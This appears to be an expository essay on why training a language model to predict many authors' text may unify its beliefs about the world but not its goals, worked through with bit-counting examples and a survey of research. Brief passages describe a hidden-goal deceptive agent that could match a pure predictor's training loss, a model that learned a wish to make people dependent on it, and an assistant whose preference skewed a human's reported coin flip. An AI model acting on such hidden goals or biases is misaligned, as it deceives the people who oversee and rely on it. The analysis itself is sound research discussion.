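# Why predicting many authors' text may unify beliefs but not goals

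## What a text predictor learns from, and what the claim says

A large language model is a neural network that its developers first train to predict text. The text comes from millions of people, including encyclopedia editors, novelists and strangers quarrelling on forums, who live in the same world but want different things from it. Because they all write about the same rivers, prices and wars, a network can predict their text better by keeping one store of facts and using it for every author. Their aims conflict, so the network does better to infer each writer's aims from the text. If this argument is right, training on text pushes a model towards a single set of beliefs but not towards a single set of goals. Much depends on how far authors' beliefs agree, since people are also wrong about the world in different ways.

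### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, whose software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". At each training step, the network receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token the author actually wrote more probable. If the network gave that token probability p, the penalty is log₂(1/p) bits, so the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, and zero for certainty. The average penalty is called the loss, and training consists of lowering it.

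Suppose three newspaper columnists write about a dam. Adams and Brandt agree that it is 40 metres high and blocks the river Arle, but Adams wants to keep it and Brandt wants to remove it. The third columnist, Cole, wrongly believes that the dam has a crack and calls for its removal only for that reason.

Suppose a predictor reaches the words "The dam's height in metres is" and assigns equal probability to 64 numbers. Its loss on the correct number is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Once its weights encode the fact and it gives "40" a probability of 0.95, the loss falls to 0.07 bits, whichever columnist is writing. After "The dam should", the next word is "stay" or "go" depending on whether Adams or Brandt is writing, which no fact about the dam settles. At even odds the loss is 1 bit, and the predictor can reduce it only by using the earlier sentences to identify the columnist.

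These are bits in the ordinary sense of computer storage. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any next-token predictor into a file compressor. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the slice for the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and so on through the text. The width of the last slice is the product of all the probabilities, and a binary fraction that identifies a slice of width w needs about log₂(1/w) digits. Anyone with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the text. Since the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the length of the file is about the sum of the token penalties. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for a whole text. It also gives the converse, a way to turn a suitable compressor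 into a predictor whose loss on each text is at most the length of that text's code. This is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that the usual way of training language models already aims for maximum compression.

The equivalence between prediction and compression covers only the text, not the predictor. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by how well they compress documents, excludes the bits needed to store the model's parameters. A full description length includes both the bits needed to write down the model and the bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. Without the bits for the model, loss on the training text can be equally low whether a network stores one shared record of the dam's height or three separate correct ones, one per columnist. An argument for sharing therefore needs a further premise. A limit on the network's size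 would be enough, as would a tendency of training to find simple solutions, or the need to predict what Brandt will write about a height that only Adams has mentioned so far. Even when a short description exists, there may be no efficient way to find it, a gap that *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) makes central to its survey of the field.

### The author behind the text

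Ordinary training text carries no labels for its authors' beliefs or goals. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, sets out how they shape it all the same, using the belief-desire-intention model, a general account of agents that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief B represents the current state of the world, for instance as probabilities over the states it might be in. A desire D ranks possible future states. Text then comes about in three steps:

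1. The population supplies an author with beliefs and desires: (B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D).
2. The author forms an intention to communicate something: I ~ p_intention(I | B, D).
3. The author writes an utterance: U ~ p_utterance(U | I).

The sign "~" marks a random draw from the distribution on its right, and the bar means "given". A training corpus contains only the utterances. B, D and I are latent variables, which shape the text without appearing in it. What a language model approximates is the distribution of utterances once one has added up every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have produced them:

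p(U) = Σ p_agent(B, D) × p_intention(I | B, D) × p_utterance(U | I)

The hidden variables still matter to a predictor that never observes them. "The dam should go" could come from Brandt, who wants a free-running river, or from Cole, who fears a collapse. The next sentence will probably concern salmon in Brandt's column and engineers' reports in Cole's, so a predictor that tracks which beliefs and desires fit the text so far needs fewer bits for the rest. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as a mixture:

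p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the context, u is the next utterance, and z is the author's hidden state, which includes emotions as well as beliefs and goals. The prediction is an average over possible authors, weighted by how well each fits the context. The weights are spread over many people when there is little context, and become more concentrated with a longer sample of someone's writing.

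Andreas grants that this story is simplified, since people write some text with no particular communicative intention and automated processes produce more. The world itself appears in none of the three steps. It affects the text only through B, because people form beliefs by observing things. In Andreas's working definition, a belief is a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about the agent's past observations, while a desire is independent of those observations and carries a lot of information about the agent's actions. Adams and Brandt have observed the same dam, so their beliefs about it have a common cause and will tend to agree. Their desires also have some common causes, since nearly everyone wants to avoid drowning, but these are weaker, so the whole argument rests on a difference of degree.

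### Base models, post-training and personas

A base model is a network trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on dialogues and reinforce the replies they prefer. A persona is a character, real or invented, whose text a model can produce. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that base models learn to simulate many personas and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

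Researchers disagree about what a persona includes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the latent characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) instead suggests understanding a persona as a context-dependent configuration of the model's beliefs. The difference matters because part of the dispute is whether a change of character brings a change of beliefs.

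A mixture over authors describes base models much better than assistants. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions (instruction tuning is a common form of post-training) on conversations that included people talking to each other and people talking to chatbots. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, but the tuned models predicted their own output very well and human replies much less well. In terms of the mixture, post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of the context. Steady goals in an assistant may therefore come from post-training, and they are weak evidence about what prediction alone rewards.

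### What a model stores, attributes and writes

When a model continues one of Cole's columns, its weights may store that the dam is sound, while it may infer from the context that Cole believes the dam is cracked. It outputs "the crack is widening". People call each of these three things the model's belief. The world model is what the weights store about how things are, regardless of who is writing, and the author model is what the model infers about the writer. The output can follow the author model without changing the stored fact.

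In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) start from the puzzle that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, in the role of Aristotle, assert the opposite. The words alone do not show whether anything inside the model has changed. To investigate, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements and then scored other statements with it. They warn that, instead of belief, such a probe may be detecting a closely related property, like coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

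Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs in its behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a model 16 questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, a degree of belief, could predict the answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked those answers with a score of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good fit shows that the answers are consistent with one another. It does not show whether the belief belongs to the base model, to a persona or to a single conversation, a question that Smolin and Wilder raise but do not claim to settle. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes what he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to conversation threads, and denies that the things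 we talk to are abstract models.

"Belief" can be a functional term here. For Lopez-Sola and colleagues, a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. The argument about training also doesn't depend on whether a model playing a role has the character's mental states, simulates them or merely generates a fiction. Philosophers dispute this question, and *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the third view.

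The same distinction applies to goals. The author model may include Brandt's wish for a free-running river, and the output may argue for demolition. Neither implies that the weights hold a goal about the dam that would bias the text whichever author was being predicted. In *one path to coherence conditionalization*, the pseudonymous forum writer porby argues that an ideal predictor would have no such goal. It would be indifferent to states of the world, and any preferences it could be said to have would concern only its own outputs given its inputs. porby does not claim that training naturally produces such a predictor. *On the functional self of LLMs*, another forum post, likewise finds no reason for a base model to identify with any of the people it predicts.

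A test by Marks and colleagues suggests what a stored preference would look like. They wrote a message in which a human flips a coin to decide which of two tasks the assistant must do, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and had the model fill in the result. In one version, the post-trained model continued with "heads", the outcome that led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The underlying base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The result was part of the human's message, and a fair coin flip doesn't depend on what the human wants, so the assistant's preference had affected text that was not the assistant's.

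### The claim and the objection

The claim is that a text predictor benefits from having one world model but not from having one set of goals. A fact stored once helps it predict everyone who writes about that fact. But a goal that helps it predict Adams makes Brandt harder to predict, and it can usually infer from the context whose goals apply. The objection is that authors disagree about facts as well, so the predictor must also infer false beliefs like Cole's from the context, and its beliefs then need not be more unified than its goals.

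Andreas largely agrees with the objection. If the people who wrote a corpus hold incompatible beliefs, Andreas sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition, and attributes beliefs only to the individual agents that the model represents in context.

The two views lead to different expectations. If one world model serves all authors, the language model should give the dam's height correctly in a column in Brandt's style even if only Adams has mentioned it. A truth probe should still score "the dam is sound" as true while the model writes as Cole, and further training that changes the height in one columnist's voice should change it in the others. If the model is wrong about the dam, it should also make the same mistake however it is asked. Wolfram and Schein tested gpt-4o for this consistency in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*. Its mistakes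 stayed the same across phrasings and languages, but substantially different prompts that drew on the same information often produced inconsistent answers.

The claim implies the opposite for goals. A base model's choices should change with the columnist it is imitating, no strong preference should persist across all authors, and teaching the model that Brandt wants something new should not change the wishes it attributes to Adams. On the objector's view, beliefs should vary with the author too. The model should represent the crack as present or absent depending on the author, in its activations as well as its text. Where authors are evenly split, a model with no particular author to imitate should have no settled answer.

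Cole's column can't show which view is right, because a good predictor would mention the crack on either one. A useful test needs a case where the fact the model stores differs from the belief it attributes to the writer. The forum post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes such a test. The instructions before a conversation tell the model that the Qwen3 assistant falsely believes chlorine gas is harmless, and the user then asks about chlorine. The model will warn the user if it answers from what it stores as true, and will repeat the mistake if it predicts what a mistaken assistant would write. The result could differ from one belief to another. A model might store the height and the river once, for all writers, but treat the crack as a fact about one writer, as it does Brandt's wish to remove the dam.

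## The compression argument, worked through in bits

We can decide whether a predictor should store something once for all writers or infer it again for each one by counting the bits each choice takes. The usual rule is the minimum description length principle, which, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, selects the model with the smallest total description length, counting the bits for both the model and the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a two-part code, in which Alice sends Bob a model and then sends the data in a code he can read only with that model. A richer model makes the first message longer and the second shorter, so the choice of model depends on their combined length.

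When many authors wrote the data, the total looks like this:

L = L(W) + Σ_d [ L(z_d) + L(x_d | W, z_d) ]

L stands for a number of bits, W for the world model, x_d for the text of document d, and z_d for the beliefs, aims and style of its author. W is outside the sum, so its bits count only once, however many documents there are, while each document adds its own z_d. Information that is the same for all authors therefore takes the fewest bits in W, and whatever differs between them has to go into z_d. W also has to hold general knowledge about people, including what somebody with a given aim tends to recommend.

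*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) treats training a language model as constructing such a code. The first part is the network, including its architecture and parameters, and the second is the corpus compressed using that network. Training loss measures only the second part.

The loss does include the bits needed for learning when it is counted with a prequential code. In this code, Alice sends the documents one at a time and encodes each with a model fitted to the earlier ones. She never has to send the model, because Bob can fit the same one to what he has already received. A new fact takes bits the first time it comes up and few or none afterwards. If a network reads each document only once, the sum of its losses during training is the length of a code of this kind. A network that carries a fact over from one author to the next will then have a lower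 total than one that has to learn it again for each.

### A thousand facts

Suppose the world contains 1,000 yes/no facts, and someone who knew nothing would give even odds on each. A million documents each state 20 of these facts, and every author is truthful. The words that show which fact an author is discussing take the same number of bits under any scheme, so we can leave them out of the count.

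Without a shared model, the code must specify every statement. Each statement takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so a document of 20 statements takes 20 bits, and the corpus of 1,000,000 documents takes 20 × 1,000,000 = 20 million bits.

With a shared model, the code begins with a table of the 1,000 answers at 1 bit each. The table determines every statement in every document, so each statement has probability 1 and takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The total is 1,000 bits, which is 20,000 times shorter. A prequential code gives the same total without a table, since each answer takes 1 bit at its first mention and 0 bits after that.

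The gap is wide because the average fact comes up in 20,000 documents. A real network would need more than 1 bit per fact, because it must also store how to find the fact when it is relevant. At 100 bits per fact, the table would take 100,000 bits, still only 1/200 of the 20 million bits. But a fact that appears in only 50 documents would then take 100 bits to store and save only 50, so the shortest code would leave it out.

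This argument depends heavily on the authors being truthful. Statements like Cole's about the crack would take extra bits to encode, and the number of extra bits depends on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Eight aims

Now suppose that each of the million documents also makes ten yes/no recommendations. There are eight equally common aims. Each aim determines all ten answers, no two aims give the same ten, and the answer to each recommendation is yes under four aims and no under the other four. For example, an author may or may not care about each of wild rivers, low taxes and local jobs. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 aims, and each recommendation can depend on one of these three concerns.

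A predictor could infer the author's aim from the context, as in the context-conditioned mixture from the previous section. It needs a table of what each aim recommends, which takes 8 × 10 = 80 bits once. Each document then adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits, enough to pick out one of the eight aims. The predictor incurs these 3 bits as losses on the early recommendations. If the first three recommendations concern rivers, taxes and jobs in turn, each adds 1 bit of loss. The first rules out four aims, the second rules out two more, and the third leaves one. The other seven recommendations are then certain and add no loss. The total is the same in any other order, because each full set of ten answers has a probability of 1/8.

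A predictor could also ignore the context and blend the authors' answers. Since the authors split evenly on every recommendation, it gives each answer a probability of one half and needs 10 × 1 = 10 bits per document.

Alternatively, the predictor could always give the answers of one of the eight aims a probability of 0.99, whoever is writing. Each recommendation then takes log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits to encode if the author agrees with that aim's answer, and log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits if the author disagrees. Half the authors disagree on any given recommendation, so the average is (0.0145 + 6.64) / 2 = 3.33 bits, and ten recommendations take about 33 bits.

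| Predictor | Bits stored once | Bits per document | Bits for a million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the aim from context | 80 | 3 | 3 million |
| Blends all aims 50/50 | 0 | 10 | 10 million |
| Commits to one aim at 99% | 10 | 33.3 | 33 million |

The committed predictor applies one row of the 80-bit table of goals to everybody, and it does more than three times worse than the blend, which contains no knowledge of anybody's aims. But knowing what different people want does help prediction. The full table saves 7 million bits compared with blending, or 87,500 for every bit stored, while the table of facts saves about 20,000 per bit. With these numbers, a network short of space should learn what people want before it learns the facts.

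Most of the 33 bits come from never updating, and a predictor that has only a default aim needs far fewer. Suppose it starts every document 99% sure of its default aim and divides the other 1% equally among the remaining seven, but revises these odds as it reads. A document with the default aim takes 0.0145 bits, and any other takes log₂ 700 = 9.45. The average is 8.3 bits, which is less than the blend takes. With a starting confidence of 50%, the average falls to 3.5 bits, only half a bit above the minimum. Training should still weaken such a default, since even odds take no more room to store. But the pressure against it is far weaker than the pressure against an aim that persists despite the text, and the two kinds of aim would look alike in a model that had very little context.

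### Steering one predictor towards many aims

The context determines which row of the table applies, so whoever writes the context can choose the row. This is an instance of what writers on AI alignment call the prediction orthogonality thesis, that a model trained to predict can produce the behaviour of agents who pursue any aim, well or badly, up to the limit of the model's own ability. The name recalls an older thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A model doesn't become an agent with a particular aim by getting very good at prediction, and it can still predict foolish authors.

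In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think the thesis is basically right, and they add a reason why a predictor that can imitate many agents still needs a single model of the world. They compare the training corpus to footage from a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events into internet text and then into scraped, filtered and tokenised training data. To predict the footage, a model has to represent both the world and the camera. They find it implausible that a large model could simulate one author at a time without their surroundings, because what people write depends heavily on what is happening around them. They do expect the simulation to be more detailed for an author's immediate environment than for distant events.

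On this account, the model treats a prompt as evidence and infers the hidden states that would most probably have produced it. Their example is a text in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about Hubinger might infer that he wants to be near family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead. The motive that a predictor attributes to an author therefore depends on what it has stored about the world, so W and z are less separate than they are in the formula.

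Steering a well-calibrated predictor toward an aim that one author in eight holds takes about 3 bits of evidence from the context. An aim that one author in a million holds takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. If nobody in the corpus holds an aim, the table has no row for it, and the predictor would have to assemble it from parts of other aims.

The thesis describes what a predictor can do, but a trained network may not be a pure predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other systems that might produce the same abilities, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Counting bits does little to distinguish these. If an agent with a hidden goal predicted every author perfectly throughout training, its loss would equal that of a pure predictor, and its only disadvantage would be the extra bits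 needed to store the goal. The compression argument therefore applies almost exclusively to goals that affect the predicted text during training.

### The companion argument from feedback

A better-known argument also concludes that beliefs converge and goals do not, but for a different reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect powerful AI to be lethal. Questions about what the environment is like, or which actions have which effects, have something close to a single answer. An agent with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and in Yudkowsky's phrase "reality hits back". Training can then correct the belief in a way that fits with everything else the agent has learned. The choice of a utility function, which ranks the outcomes an agent might bring about, has no such single answer. Many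 utility functions are stable, meaning that an agent that reflected on its goals would keep them. If a goal matches the training signal in the cases seen in training but departs from it elsewhere, nothing in the world corrects it.

A more recent essay, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, gives two examples. In the first, training has left a model with the false rule that the answers to logarithm problems usually begin with the digit 2. When the model uses such an answer in code that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, the code performs badly, and the model can trace the fault and drop the rule. In the second, training was meant to make the model value niceness, but also left it with a wish to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this wish, but whether it tries to get rid of it depends on what else it currently values, because no failure like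 the one in the bridge code shows that the wish is a mistake. The essay draws the same contrast in people, who try to calm the adrenaline that evolution gave them when it hurts their performance on a mathematics test, but feel no need to stop using condoms, even though condoms defeat the purpose for which evolution gave them sexual desire.

Developers can answer that they do correct a model's goals, because they train it on human preferences, and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) responds to those data exactly as it responds to text. But Yudkowsky notes that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns their ratings faithfully learns the errors too. Another reply is that a good world model already represents what people value, so training would only have to point at something the network has stored, and a pointer is short. In the example of the eight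 aims, the table takes 80 bits but choosing a row takes 3. This count doesn't tell us whether the training signal points at the right row.

The feedback argument concerns an agent that acts and meets the consequences, which expose its false beliefs to correction but not its goals. That asymmetry disappears in text prediction, where only the next token can correct the network. The token corrects the network for predicting "sound" where Cole wrote "cracked", although the dam is sound, and equally for predicting "stay" where Brandt wrote "go". On Yudkowsky's argument, an agent may well end up with one strong goal, though nobody can foresee which, whereas on the compression argument, a base model should have no goal that persists across authors. The feedback argument is therefore more relevant to post-training, where developers reward a model for what it does, than to text prediction.

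### Do different networks arrive at one picture of reality?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a broader version of the premise that one world model serves all authors. They propose that networks with different training data and objectives, including some that see only images and others that see only text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. A representation here is the list of numbers into which a network turns an input. They expect convergence because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, and because larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. They also expect networks to tend toward simple solutions, much as the two-part code favors a short L(W).

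Their mathematical argument uses an idealised world of separate events, in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. Consider a network that learns to tell which observations occur close together. Under mild conditions, the similarity that its representations give to two observations a and b equals the following quantity, up to a constant:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This is their pointwise mutual information, which is 2 bits if a and b occur together four times as often as they would by chance. A picture and its caption stand for the same event, so the quantity is the same whether the network learns from pictures or captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only when observations match events one to one. Text by many authors doesn't meet this condition, because Adams and Brandt describe the same dam in different words, and Cole describes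 a crack that isn't there.

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the nearest neighbours of the image according to a vision model and those of the caption according to a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether this means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

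Several groups re-examined the evidence in 2026. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the original test used only 1,024 pairs, so two models could pick the same neighbours simply because nothing closer was available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, a vision model might pick an image of a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car in any pose. The agreement held steady when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that agreement improves with stronger language models but levels off for recent ones.

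Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, looked for bias in the similarity measures. Wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when the inputs are unrelated, so they shuffled the pairs to measure how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected for it. The correlation between language ability and one measure that compares all the inputs at once fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They interpret this to mean that networks become similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

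These results conflict less than they seem to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measures differ in strictness, so the same two models can pass one and fail another. Part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found occurs because ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger collection. Gröger and colleagues may have lost the trend because they corrected a maximum taken over all pairs of layers. The trend kept its direction when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. They regard convergence of the whole structure as an open question.

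There are also doubts about what any such agreement would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to, and notes that the measured similarity depends on which inputs researchers choose. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure is not enough to show that networks represent the same reality, because some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations.

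This literature offers modest support for the compression argument. Networks seem to arrive at similar broad categories, as one would expect if a shared world shaped them, but these tests have not established agreement on details as fine as the height of a particular dam. Even complete convergence would not settle the question of goals. People's aims are part of the reality that text records, so two networks could converge on the same table of eight aims without either having an aim of its own. Huh and colleagues also compare one network with another, whereas the compression argument concerns the many authors whose text a single network predicts.

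### Goals that authors share

In the example of the eight aims, every recommendation splits the authors evenly, but real authors agree on a great deal. Suppose that all eight aims give the same answer on six of the ten recommendations, such as whether to warn the town before a flood, and differ only on the other four. The code can store the six common answers once and the other four separately for each aim, which takes 6 + 8 × 4 = 38 bits instead of 80. A predictor that gives each of the six common answers 99% probability loses only 6 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.09 bits per document. On these six recommendations, prediction rewards committing to one answer, as it did for the height of the dam.

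Counting bits does not distinguish a fact from a wish that everybody shares. Whether something belongs in W depends on how much authors agree on it, so the contrast between beliefs and goals follows only to the extent that people agree more about facts than about what to do. Some recommendations fall in between, because most but not all authors make them. If nine in ten authors want something, a predictor with no context does best to give it a probability of 0.9, which uses 0.47 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for an even guess. A base model should therefore lean towards common aims until the text indicates otherwise, and this lean could be mistaken for a preference of the model's own.

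Conflicting aims can also be built from the same parts. In the example, each recommendation depends on whether the author cares about rivers, taxes or jobs, and on whether that concern leads to a yes or a no. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 possibilities, or log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits per recommendation, so all ten take 26 bits rather than 80. With 1,000 recommendations, this would save about 5,400 bits. A short code would describe every author's aims in terms of a few common values, but it would still need 3 bits in each document to specify which of these values the author holds.

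The same goes for how people pursue their ends. Adams and Brandt want opposite things, but both need votes, money and allies, and both will avoid annoying the mayor before the meeting. Suppose a routine for working out the steps towards a given end takes 10,000 bits. A network that stores it once, with the end as an input, needs 70,000 fewer bits than one with a separate routine for each of the eight aims. MIRI's essay contains the related claim that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and that no such core exists for alignment with human wishes.

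So a predictor could reuse one planner and one way of representing preferences for every persona, and still have no single preference. This qualifies the claim that goals stay separate, because the shared part of the model would already contain most of what makes an agent effective, and the context would determine only the aim. If post-training then fixed the aim, it would need to add only 3 bits to select one of the eight.

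### What a real network finds

The calculations so far compare the shortest codes of various kinds. But training adjusts the weights of one particular network, and a code that is short on paper may be long for that network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the architecture as an implicit prior, which gives some hypotheses shorter codes than others. In the paper's construction, the code length for a hypothesis depends on what share of the possible weight settings comes close to it. A share of one in a thousand corresponds to about 10 bits, and one in a million to about 20. A single table of facts that serves every author will have a short code in this sense only if many weight settings implement it.

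*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that universal two-part codes exist. The shortest total length under such a code exceeds that under any other two-part code by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. With enough text the constant hardly matters, so the choice of code is less of a concern. But the proof is about the shortest total length, and training may not reach it.

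Networks can fit data without finding a rule. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which deep networks memorised millions of randomly assigned labels, which followed no rule. A large network could similarly keep one record of the dam's height for newspaper columns and another for engineering reports, and predict both well.

A small network has no room for such copies, and it also has to leave some facts out. Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on facts about invented individuals, some of whom came up far more often than others. The small models learned only the most common facts, while larger ones also learned rarer ones. At each size, models failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, even after ample training, and gave false answers instead. The pressure to share one copy across authors is therefore greatest in networks that have no room for rare facts in any form.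 The single world model expected from this argument would cover what many authors mention, and might not include a dam that came up in only a few columns.

By the same reasoning, a network short of space should learn common aims before rare ones. If nine in ten authors had the same aim, a predictor with room for only one row of the table would store that row and apply it to everybody with high confidence. Its text would then show the same goal for every author, because the network was too small to tell them apart.

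## The objection from authors' false beliefs

The table of a thousand facts saved so many bits because every author in that example stated the facts correctly. Real authors make mistakes, and the loss doesn't label Cole's "cracked" as an error or Brandt's "go" as a wish. The objection is that a predictor therefore infers beliefs afresh from each context, as it does goals, so training is no more likely to unify beliefs than goals.

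### Text records what authors believe

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) contains the clearest formal version of this point, though the paper is about how much of the meaning of sentences a perfect predictor could recover from text alone. In its theory, an ideal language model learns an average over possible authors, as in the context-conditioned mixture, but the authors differ only in what they believe about the world.

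One set of beliefs might belong to the legendary Viking Ragnar Loðbrók and another to a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Merrill and colleagues add in a footnote that the speakers in their theory need only say what they believe, so the theory is consistent with a model that learns falsehoods from its training text.

An ideal model would still learn which sentences follow from which, and this is the same for every speaker. Suppose speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Anyone who believes "The dam has a deep crack" (x) also believes "The dam has a crack" (y), so after writing x, they are exactly as likely to write y as to write x again. If some speakers believed x without believing y, then y would be less likely than a second x. So x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Merrill and colleagues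 prove a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief. The equation holds whether or not the dam has a crack, so a predictor could learn all the logic that speakers share and still have no information about which of them is right.

Real models seem to learn part of this logic. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test for informative speakers to several families of models. The test detected entailment well above chance, but mostly with its sign reversed. Under the theory, people rarely write what they have already implied, but the models generally gave such sentences a higher probability than others, probably because people repeat and explain themselves. In the six collections of text they checked, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, at least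 a hundred times more than the theory would allow.

Andreas gives the example of continuing "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To do this well, a predictor must work out what else someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe, even though that belief is false and rare. Andreas's conclusion that a model trained on such a mix of authors need not have any beliefs of its own seems too broad. Authors who disagree about rutabagas can still agree that the dam is 40 metres high, and if the model gives the same height for every author, it meets nearly every requirement for having a belief about the height.

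Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, object instead that a belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of a base model is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. A false picture of the world could even predict best, if it is simpler and fits the text. Suppose that every columnist rounds the depth of a reservoir to 30 metres. A model then predicts their text better by storing 30 than the surveyed 31.4. Hofweber and colleagues also see no reason to require a base model to be consistent, because it learns from text full of contradictions, whereas people learn from a world without any. They make an exception for models that developers have trained further to be truthful.

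The forum post *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* goes further, calling a language model's picture of the world "a bunch of fragments" and claiming that the model switches between implicit pictures as it changes character. The post cites a chatbot that answered a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter novels, as evidence that the chatbot probably has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality. A commenter replied that the chatbot had placed bludgers in the Harry Potter universe. The post also acknowledges that people switch between models of the world, since nobody chooses a restaurant by simulating its atoms. Having several such models is therefore a sign of incoherence only if they disagree about the same thing.

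### Imitative falsehoods

An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because the answer is likely in its training text. For example, a model may say that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis because people write that it does. The term comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of questions that some people answer wrongly. The paper contrasts imitative falsehoods with errors that come from poor learning. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643. People don't commonly believe that answer, and the model gave it because it had not learned to multiply. Better learning should remove such errors but make imitative falsehoods more common, and the larger models in the paper's tests were indeed generally less truthful.

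Language models give some false answers because the relevant facts appear too rarely to learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training on error-free text would still produce a model that makes errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, they expect a base model to invent answers for at least 20% of them. An invented birthday isn't anybody's belief, so a false answer supports the objection only if some group of authors gives that answer.

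According to *AI Deception* (2023), models that imitate false text have an incentive to learn the false claims in it, because imitating text is a different goal from modelling the world accurately. But as with Cole's crack, the model would produce the same text whether it stored the claim about knuckles as true or stored only that many people write it. Which one a network with limited space would store depends partly on how many bits each takes.

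### Errors as exceptions

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no facts, some authors might be truthful while others share a set of beliefs that is wrong about 50 of them. A predictor could store a second complete table of 1,000 bits for the mistaken authors, or it could store only which 50 answers to reverse.

Identifying one fact among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, so a list of 50 takes 498. The order of the list doesn't matter, and ignoring its 50! possible orders subtracts log₂ 50! = 214 bits, which leaves 284. Ruling out lists that repeat a fact reduces this to 282. The result equals log₂ C(1000, 50), where C(1000, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 facts from 1,000. Both systems together then take 1,282 bits instead of 2,000.

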